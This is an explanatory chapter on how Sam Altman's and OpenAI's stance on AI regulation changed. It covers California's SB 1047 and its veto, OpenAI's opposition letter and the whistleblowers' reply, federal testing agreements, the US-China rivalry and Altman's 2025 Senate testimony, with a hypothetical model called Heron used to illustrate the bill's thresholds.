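In 2024 California nearly made promises like these law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, eleven days after Altman had said on *All-In* that he was concerned about most of the California proposals he had seen. Wiener softened the bill in mid-August after hearing from AI companies, and OpenAI publicly opposed the softened version a few days later.

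### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, took on the same duties if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that made smaller changes took on none of these duties. The original developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies were safe too.

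The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving at least gross negligence. Other harms of comparable gravity counted as well. Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

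The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The phrase comes from negligence law, where a court asks what a careful person in the same position would have done. Here the court would consider the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Companies would still write their own safety rules, as OpenAI had done with its Preparedness Framework, but they would have to publish and follow them, and could be taken to court if they were careless.

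### Heron under the bill

Heron, the imaginary frontier model, takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing costs about $167 million, so the bill would have covered Heron. The smaller Wren, at about $50 million, would have fallen below both the bill's computing threshold and its cost threshold.

Before training began, Heron's developer would have had to protect the model against even highly skilled thieves and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. It would also have had to write the protocol, setting out tests for critical harm, including harm from modified copies, and saying when it would shut Heron down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The developer would then have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance,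 publish the protocol without its trade secrets and dangerous details, and send that version to the state attorney general, who could ask to see the rest.

Suppose the tests show that Heron can guide a biology student through making a pathogen. The developer adds safeguards, tests again, and keeps records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It must then decide whether the remaining risk of critical harm is unreasonable. If it is, the developer can't release Heron or use it inside the company for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. If it isn't, the developer can release Heron without anyone's permission. Within 30 days it must send the attorney general a statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, that assesses what critical harm Heron could do and the risk that the protocol won't prevent it.

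From 2026 an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general if someone stole Heron's weights, or if Heron acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For Heron, those maximums would be about $17 million and $50 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and could ask a court to order a developer to comply before anyone was harmed. The bill did not give private citizens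 a new right to sue like the one Senator Hawley had proposed in 2023.

The bill barred developers from using contracts to stop staff from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Employees could go to court if a company silenced or punished them. The former OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June had complained that existing whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity. The bill didn't protect employees who went to a newspaper.

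### What Altman had asked for

Altman had called for most of this in 2023 and 2024, though he had always pictured a national or global regulator. He told TIME in 2023 that he hoped his proposed rules would become global "at some point".

| Altman's request | SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Safety tests, with models that fail kept off the market | Developers design and run the tests, and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
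| Audits by outside experts | Yearly independent audits from 2026 |
| An agency that issues and revokes licences | No licences; the attorney general can sue |
| An exemption for small firms | Nothing below $100 million in training costs |
| Rules that an agency can keep up to date | Yearly updates of the compute threshold, audit rules and guidance, due from 2027 |
| National rules and an international agency | One state's law, which gives way to federal law |

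The bill was milder than Altman's Senate plan in the most important respect, because it did not require an official to approve a model before release. Its audits were also narrower, since they would have checked whether the developer had complied with the law, while Altman had wanted outside experts to say whether a model met a safety standard. The two took a similar approach to small firms, but the threshold Altman accepted on *All-In*, a $10 billion computer, would have exempted more companies.

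The bill also limited how far regulators could widen its coverage. California's Government Operations Agency would reset the threshold for the number of operations each year, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models whose members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated. But the agency couldn't lower the minimum cost of $100 million, which would rise with inflation. At the prices used for Heron, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so lowering the operations threshold below that would have had no effect. As computing got cheaper, more models would have fallen below the minimum cost and outside the bill.

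### OpenAI's letter and the replies

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it shared the bill's aim of safe development but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter.

Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should act, rather than the states. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. He feared that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. He thought states should deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centers and power plants. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

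According to Fortune (2024), Wiener said the claim that companies would leave California was a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That is a good answer to a company thinking of moving to Texas, but it doesn't quite answer a point Kwon had borrowed from Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, who thought developers might "simply not release models in California". Even so, few companies would give up customers in a state of nearly 40 million people to avoid writing a safety protocol, and OpenAI had stayed in Europe after Altman talked of leaving in 2023.

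Wiener also said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, as Kwon objected to giving the attorney general and the new board responsibility for national security matters, but not to the tests, audits or incident reports themselves.

Two former OpenAI employees replied more harshly the next day. William Saunders had been on its technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo was the researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is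 on the table, he opposes it".

They accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety procedures by deploying GPT-4 too early in India. They also argued that the bill mostly asked for things OpenAI had already promised to the White House and in Seoul, and mainly differed in making companies show the public that they were keeping their word. This is largely true, since OpenAI had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't contain. But the bill's yearly audits, 72-hour reports and threat of a lawsuit were new.

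They quoted Altman saying that OpenAI would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", but he wrote that in an email to Elon Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. His Senate testimony, which they also cited, is much more relevant evidence against him. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and pointed to Kwon's letter.

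### The federal alternative

OpenAI preferred federal rules before it opposed Wiener's bill. Altman had taken his licensing plan to Congress, and three months before the letter he had said on *All-In* that he feared the states would all make their own rules. Kwon's point about expertise is also reasonable, since the federal government has classified information about weapons that a state attorney general lacks.

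But the bill already allowed for much of this. It didn't apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. It required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and state officials had to keep their own guidance and audit rules consistent with the institute's.

Kwon's letter listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The CREATE AI Act would widen access to computing and other resources for AI research, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train more people to work with AI. None of them would have made a company test a model or withhold a dangerous one. Saunders and Kokotajlo called them "woefully inadequate" as a substitute for SB 1047. OpenAI also supported President Biden's executive order, but the order's reporting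 rule didn't stop anyone from releasing a model that had done badly in tests.

Altman himself had said at Brookings that he doubted Congress would act, and Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by December 2026. Waiting for federal legislation therefore meant relying on voluntary commitments for at least two more years.

### What the testing agreement allowed

On 29 August, a week after OpenAI's letter and the same day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements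 jointly with its British counterpart.

Altman welcomed the agreement in a post on X quoted by SC Media, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". He didn't mention SB 1047, but because the bill was on its way to Newsom, the remark reads like an argument against it.

Unlike the bill, the agreement provided for testing by the government itself. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, it went deeper than the earlier voluntary commitments because officials could now review the models. But Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that a memorandum of understanding of this kind isn't legally binding. NIST announced no minimum time for the tests and no power to delay a release. If the institute found that Heron could help someone make a pathogen, it could tell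 the developer, but the developer could still release Heron immediately, which might have been illegal under SB 1047.

The agreement lasted into the Trump administration. By May 2026 the administration had renegotiated it and signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

### Anthropic, Congress and the veto

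Anthropic had also disliked the original bill, and its main request was that the state act only after a model had caused harm. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener was happy with the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. One researcher at a leading AI company told the magazine that safety colleagues there seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

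The final text was a compromise. The attorney general could seek the largest penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but could ask for a court order earlier. Anthropic then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance and that its burden on companies was "feasible", according to Saunders and Kokotajlo, who disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, goes slightly further and describes Anthropic as having come out in support.

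The same blog lists OpenAI, Meta and Google as opponents of SB 1047 and Elon Musk's xAI as a supporter. The bill put its costs on the richest developers and spared nearly everybody else, so it offered those developers little protection from competition. Opposition from three of them is relevant to the argument that leading companies want regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals.

Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a 7 August letter to Wiener in which Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she rarely contacted the state legislature but felt "an obligation to provide input". Eight members of Congress then urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The Assembly passed it anyway on 28 August, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved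 the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

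His worry about smaller models was close to the one Altman had raised at Brookings, and it has held up just as well. SB 1047 would have kept its threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the end of 2026, which was too high to cover most of that year's Claude models, going by what Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because if Heron can help someone make a pathogen, it is dangerous even though most customers use it to write emails. The complaint resembles the argument IBM's Christina Montgomery made to the Senate in 2023 for regulating uses instead of models.

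Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. A year later he signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He wished Newsom's office had raised these points while he could still amend the bill. He also said that nobody could enforce the industry's voluntary commitments, which "rarely work out well for the public", and that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

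### The Oprah Winfrey interview

On 12 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Altman appeared on *AI and the Future of Us*, Oprah Winfrey's prime-time ABC special. He told her that one of the first things to do was "to get the government to start figuring out how to do safety testing" of AI systems, as it does for aircraft and new medicines. He said this was already happening, probably meaning the agreement with the AI Safety Institute. He also said he spoke to someone in government every few days.

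Quartz, which quoted these remarks, wrote that they contrasted with OpenAI's conduct, and gave the break-up of the Superalignment team as its example. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is a stronger example of a conflict with what Altman told Winfrey, because a company can close a research team and still want the government to run tests.

A drug company has to test a new medicine on people in several stages, usually over years, and can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the results and approved it. SB 1047 required no such approval and let developers design their own tests, so the system Altman praised was far stricter than the bill his company was trying to stop.

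Altman had asked the government to start "figuring out" how to test AI, and the institute was doing that with OpenAI's help. His request is compatible with the reasonable view that the science of testing should come before a legal duty. But SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care with the tests they had, so it didn't depend on the state inventing good ones, and OpenAI was already relying on its own tests to decide what to release.

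The charge that Altman changed his mind about who should regulate AI is mostly wrong. He had asked for national and international rules since 2023 and had never asked for state ones. He also left the public case against SB 1047 to Kwon. Saunders and Kokotajlo were therefore attributing the company's position to him, although he was responsible for it as chief executive.

Their broader charge is harder to answer. In Brussels OpenAI had wanted to soften a law that was close to passing, and in Sacramento it opposed a bill that had many of the features Altman had recommended. It had a respectable reason each time. But the federal system it preferred to the California bill didn't exist, Altman didn't expect Congress to create one soon, and any such system would have taken precedence over the bill. OpenAI could also have tried to fix what it disliked in the bill, as Anthropic did. Kwon's letter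 thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions but proposed no amendments.

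## July to December 2024: US leadership, China and the incoming Trump administration

In its letter against the California bill, OpenAI warned about competition with China. Altman pointed to the same rivalry when he discussed international coordination in the second half of 2024. In May he had still sounded torn. He told Brookings that OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies", but that it also wanted AI to benefit all of humanity, including people living under governments it disagreed with. The company debated this constantly and had no answer. It had to decide, for example, where to build data centers and which countries to shut out of its services.

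Altman tentatively proposed, as his own view and not OpenAI's, a "US led coalition, but a fairly broadly inclusive one". He didn't think the rest of the world would accept a rule that only the United States could build AI data centers. Under his proposal, other countries would build their own, and everyone would accept some "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms. He called this a deal "in both directions" and compared it to the rules for nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology.

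Altman wanted China to accept some of these rules too. He expected many disagreements with its government, but thought both sides wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and "should try really hard" to agree on "some of the highest level safety issues". Later in the same hour, he said American voters should care about making the US "a major winner of this new revolution".

### "There is no third option"

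In *Who will control the future of AI?*, an essay in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI, or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power", and that there was "no third option". He predicted that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would spy on their own citizens in new ways, build new cyberweapons and force companies to share user data. He wanted "a U.S.-led global coalition of like-minded countries" to prevent this, and made four proposals.

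The first was security. AI companies and the government would work together to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. This would protect OpenAI's business, but it would also be a safety measure, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. At Brookings, Altman had imagined solving the technical problems of safety and then suffering a breach "that negates a lot of that".

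Second, policymakers would help companies build far more data centers and power plants, and the country would train more AI researchers and engineers. Third, the government would clarify how it intended to apply export controls and foreign investment rules to AI. It would specify which chips, data and code companies could put in data centers abroad, and which were so sensitive that they might have to stay in the United States. Altman asked for clarity, which could mean looser or tighter rules.

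He also wanted developers in friendly countries to have easy access to open-source models. That fits awkwardly with the first proposal, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in unfriendly countries can download them too. Presumably he meant to publish weaker models and guard the strongest, but he didn't say so.

The fourth proposal covered global norms for safety. Altman wrote that these would require the US to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue", and that poorer countries must have a role. He called an agency like the IAEA, which he had been recommending since 2023, "just one potential model" and suggested two others.

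One of Altman's proposals would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up, and add an investment fund. Countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on the fund to expand their computing capacity. Trager and colleagues had proposed enforcing AI rules by threatening a country's trade, whereas Altman's fund would pay countries to join. Countries would agree to payments more readily than to threats, but payments would have little effect on a country rich enough to buy its own chips. Altman didn't say what the protocols would contain, who would check compliance, or whether a country that broke them would have to give anything back.

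His other model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government established in 1998. ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses, so that the same web address leads to the same place everywhere. It began under American supervision and became fully independent in 2016. Altman may have liked that history, since a US-led body grew into a global one. But ICANN has an easier job than an AI regulator would, and mostly doesn't need inspectors, because nearly everyone gains from using the same addresses and a country that sets up its own cuts itself off. A country that ignores a safety rule for AI may get ahead of the countries that obey it, so enforcing the rule would probably require inspectors like the IAEA's.

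Altman's July essay divided the world into democratic and authoritarian camps but left unclear where the UAE, an autocracy, belonged. In February he had told an audience in Dubai that the UAE would be well placed to lead discussions about a global system for AI. The essay proposed a coalition of "like-minded" countries and a fund that would pay countries that accepted certain protocols, so he may have wanted to leave room for friendly autocracies. OpenAI announced a large data-center project in the UAE in May 2025.

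Altman previewed the essay by phone the day before it appeared. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he was grateful for some activity at the White House and in Congress but didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He wanted the "small 'd' democratic" world to win, and asked state governments to do more about power, water and data centers. Asked how much it mattered who won the presidential election, he said OpenAI would "proudly work with" the winner.

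### A national champion

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found the argument of Altman's essay familiar but its policies more detailed than before. It quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion". Bade said every emerging technology industry tells Washington that it is essential to American power and therefore deserves subsidies. The article also quoted Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies "stealing training data from the people who created it".

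GZERO also detected a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman never wrote that, but he didn't ask the government to require anything of OpenAI either. The lack of requirements was the main complaint of Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to make AI safety mandatory. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, he called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware", software that a company announces but never ships. He said Altman wanted investments that would help his business and had only vague suggestions about an international body.

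That is a fair description of the essay. In it, Altman proposes no safety tests, audits or licences, all of which he had asked the Senate for a year earlier. But a newspaper essay can't include everything, and he still supported testing, which he recommended to Oprah Winfrey seven weeks later.

Green-Lowe agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls, and wanted a debate about how America could "take the lead on AI safety", so he evidently thought that a country could compete and regulate at the same time. Others think the competition itself is dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If one country treats AI as a contest with China, China may mistake that country's precautions for aggression and respond in kind, leaving both in an arms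 race that neither wanted. The same objection applies to Altman's essay.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows where the two views part. Suppose two rival countries each have a company about to finish a model like Heron, and each must decide whether to spend six months testing it. Skipping the tests is worth 10 points to a country, because it gains a lead or avoids losing one, but costs it 6 points in expected accidents. Both countries skip the tests. Now add inspectors who have a 50% chance of catching a country that skips them, and a penalty of 10 points. The cost of skipping becomes

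6 + (0.5 × 10) = 11

and both countries test. But if each believes that the loser will live under the winner's rules, a lead may be worth 20 points, and the same inspectors and penalty are no longer enough.

Rivalry doesn't rule out a safety agreement, but it means the agreement needs better inspection or harsher penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, when they were at least as hostile as the US and China were in 2024. Altman's essay described the stakes of losing in alarming terms, which raises the value of a lead. It then offered three possible institutions but didn't choose the one that would carry out inspections.

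### After the election

Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November. The next day Altman posted that it was "critically important that the US maintains its lead in developing AI with democratic values", according to Fortune (2024).

Later that month, Confino (2024) reported in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’* on an interview Altman gave to Debora Spar of Harvard Business School. He told her that "in a well-functioning society this would be a government project". Since it wasn't, he thought it better for AI to develop "as an American project". He had made the point about government to reporters at Harvard in May.

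On 1 December, Altman told *Fox News Sunday* that AI needs huge amounts of infrastructure and the US had to build it at home. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman stresses need for Trump and US to lead* quotes him as saying that Trump "will be very good at that" and that "the United States and our allies need to lead this". Regulation was a small part of the coverage, although TelecomTalk's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Confident in Trump’s Support for AI* paraphrases him as saying that American leadership would need legislative safeguards as well as infrastructure.

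### The DealBook interview

Three days later Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman in New York at the DealBook Summit, the *New York Times*' annual business conference. Sorkin asked whether he had "any faith that the government, or somebody" would work out how to avoid the existential threats from superintelligent AI. Altman replied, "I have faith that researchers will figure out to avoid that," as quoted by CNN's Allison Morrow in *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star*. Altman described the threats as a set of technical problems for "the smartest people in the world", and said that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could help to solve them.

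Morrow summed this up as "Don't worry, the nerds are on it". She compared it to trusting ExxonMobil to solve the climate crisis, and wanted Altman to explain what "we'll figure it out" meant.

Morrow's criticism is partly right. Sorkin had asked about government, and Altman answered by talking about researchers. In May OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team, which worked on this problem. Using AI to help control AI is less fanciful than she suggested, since that team had planned to do it, but Altman offered no evidence that the method would work on a superintelligence.

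Altman added that even if researchers made superintelligence technically safe, "we are going to have to have some faith in our governments", and "there is going to have to be global coordination". He ended, "I assume we'll rise to the occasion, but it seems challenging." Morrow quoted this too, and thought Altman was passing responsibility to an imaginary body of rational adults. Altman had been more optimistic a year earlier. According to Fortune's *What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him* (2023), he said then that "I really think the world is going to rise to the occasion" and that everybody wanted to do the right thing.

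Altman also told Sorkin that AGI would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". Alex Heath of The Verge reported that Altman expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence, during which the world would go on "in mostly the same way", with faster growth. Altman said many of the safety problems that OpenAI and others had warned about "don't come at the AGI moment".

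This affects when rules should begin. In 2023 Altman had told Senator Hirono that licensing was for systems approaching AGI. If most of the danger comes well after AGI, governments have longer to prepare. But a model doesn't need to be an AGI to help someone make a pathogen, as OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework recognized. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability as a precaution, though hardly anyone thought it was an AGI.

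OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how AGI was defined. Microsoft's licence to its technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it, so a modest definition would have let OpenAI out of part of the deal sooner. This is a reason not to rely on "AGI" as a trigger for regulation when a developer gets to define it, though it doesn't prove that Altman was insincere.

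### Trusting Elon Musk

Trump had chosen Elon Musk to help lead an effort to cut federal spending and regulation. Musk co-founded OpenAI, was suing it, and owned a rival, xAI. Sorkin asked whether Altman feared that Musk would use his new influence against competitors. Altman said he was "not that worried" (Associated Press, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be ‘profoundly un-American’*, 2024). He said that using political power "to hurt your competitors and advantage your own businesses" would be un-American, and that he didn't think people would tolerate it or Musk would do it. He conceded that he might be wrong. He said much the same to Bloomberg in an interview published in January (Hetzner, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power*, 2025).

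The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Musk had lobbied officials to block OpenAI's data-center deal in the UAE unless it included xAI. The next month, Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that he hadn't thought Musk would abuse government power, and that "I regret to say I was wrong about that", according to *Sam Altman says he didn't think Elon Musk would abuse government power*. He thanked the administration for standing up to Musk.

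Altman had wrongly expected Musk to restrain himself, out of decency and fear of public disapproval, despite his power and strong financial motive. Voluntary safety commitments depend on the same two restraints, so the mistake is relevant to self-policing. By Altman's account, only officials with the power to refuse Musk's request stopped him.

### Bari Weiss and the Biden administration

Altman talked most directly about regulation later in December, on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him saying that "some regulation is clearly a good thing" but that too much could have "huge negative consequences". He said safety guardrails on the most powerful systems should affect only "OpenAI and a small handful of others". He didn't think current systems had "huge safety implications", but said they weren't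 "wildly far away" from having them.

Weiss raised Marc Andreessen's claim, made on her show, that the Biden administration had wanted to regulate AI so that only a few large companies survived, under government control and protected from competition. Altman said he didn't think this was true. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met the administration but nobody had proposed such an arrangement, and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out. He called regulation that reduces competition "a very bad thing".

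Altman judged the Biden administration "not that effective" overall. He made an exception for Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department housed the AI Safety Institute that was testing OpenAI's models. He said the administration should have prioritized "building out massive AI infrastructure in the U.S." and a domestic supply chain, and hoped the next one would.

By then Altman had decided to give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund, joining several technology companies and executives who wanted better relations with the new president. He said in a statement, quoted in Associated Press' *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024), that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI".

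### Did he change his position?

According to the April 2026 podcast episode *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Altman had worried under Biden that there was too little regulation, but under Trump he was "loving that the shackles have come off".

If Altman's position changed, it began to change well before Trump's victory in November. He had raised his worry about China with the Senate in 2023. In May 2024 he said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach," his *Post* essay appeared in July, and OpenAI opposed the California bill in August.

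| Question | Before July 2024 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need safety rules? | The few in the lead | The few in the lead |
| What international body? | An agency like the IAEA, with inspectors | A US-led coalition, with the IAEA as "just one potential model" |
| When does the danger become serious? | Fairly soon, and licensing should begin as systems approach AGI | Not "wildly far away", but many of the concerns come after AGI |
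| What should Washington do? | Create an agency to license and test frontier models | Start on safety testing, but put infrastructure and the supply chain first |

Altman's position on an international agency changed mostly in emphasis. He still called for global coordination at DealBook, and in 2026 he again asked for an agency like the IAEA. His remarks on the timing of the danger are too vague to support a firm conclusion.

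Altman's priorities for Washington changed. In 2023 the first reform he proposed to the Senate was a licensing agency, but he told Weiss that the next administration should prioritize infrastructure and supply chains. The two views are compatible, but a new administration can do only a few things at once, and he was advising this one to start with infrastructure. He may have judged that Trump would never agree to licensing. Even so, his new advice would have made business easier for OpenAI, which his 2023 plan would have placed under a regulator.

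On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Altman beside him. Under the plan, OpenAI and its partners would spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. That week Altman wrote on X that he had changed his perspective on Trump and thought Trump would be "incredible" for the country in many ways (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump*).

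## 2025: against approval before release and against separate state laws

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, two years after he had asked it for a licensing agency. He testified to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, wanted to discuss how to beat China. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud-computing company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also testified. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential".

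### The testimony of 8 May 2025

Cruz asked how much harm it would do if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules held any of these back, people would use a better product from somewhere else.

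Cruz had asked about approval by the government, and Altman was objecting to a government permit, a requirement he had himself proposed in 2023. He later told Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's own process. Some accounts made his answer to Cruz more extreme than it was. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript* that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems.

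Cruz's comparison with Europe was shaky. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them and report to the European Commission, but they don't need its approval to release a model. Those duties began only in August 2025, so they can't have caused the delays that Altman described to Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, as a "long process before a model can go out", though other European laws, such as those on privacy, may have. No witness corrected Cruz when he also said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a registration office for models. The legislature passed the bill easily before the governor vetoed it, and it required no permit.

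Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness whether NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards for AI. Altman's three fellow witnesses said yes. "I do not think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." He told Cruz he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them.

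That order makes sense for technical protocols like Altman's example, the one web browsers use to communicate with websites, because every company gains when all of them use the same protocol. But each company gains from a safety limit that is lenient enough for its own next model. In written answers after the hearing, Altman described a larger role for NIST, including developing ways to measure what models can do and reconciling different countries' rules for frontier models.

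Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that no Democrat on the committee was proposing "European style preapproval", and asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said it wasn't and that "some policy is good", but he thought policy could easily go too far, and had become more afraid of this "as I have learned more about how the world works". He then returned to his old comparison with airplanes and wondered aloud whether this was a bad time to use it, but Schatz thought it was an excellent time. An airliner needs a regulator's certificate before it can carry passengers, so Altman's example supports the kind of preapproval he had just called disastrous.

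Other Democrats pressed for particular rules. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked whether guardrails should depend on risk, and Altman agreed that they should. Edward Markey of Massachusetts quoted him as saying that government should hold off on privacy rules and "respond very quickly as the problems emerge". Markey said people were already losing mortgages and jobs because of biased algorithms, and he wanted companies to check algorithms for bias before deploying them.

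Schatz followed up in writing about OpenAI's voluntary commitments. Altman replied that OpenAI "remains committed" to the promises it made in Seoul in 2024. Asked the same about the 2023 White House commitments, he did not say whether OpenAI still stood by them, only that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI.

| Subject | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | An agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke a licence | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
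| Safety standards | Government should set them, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment | Industry should work them out first, and government can then adopt them |
| Outside checks | Independent audits should be required | Outside testing is an important part of OpenAI's process |
| Need for government action | "Critical" | Some policy is good, but it can easily go too far |

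Altman had changed his mind about licensing, or at least no longer defended it. In answering Cruz, he passed up an obvious chance to say that a permit for a handful of extremely powerful models needn't be heavy-handed, though Cruz's question was arguably loaded.

The following month, at a live recording of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, co-host Kevin Roose asked Altman why his enthusiasm for regulation had faded. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* quotes Altman as saying that he had become something close to jaded about "the ability of policymakers to grapple with the speed of technology". A year earlier, on *All-In*, he had given the same worry, which is a fair one, as his reason for wanting an agency.
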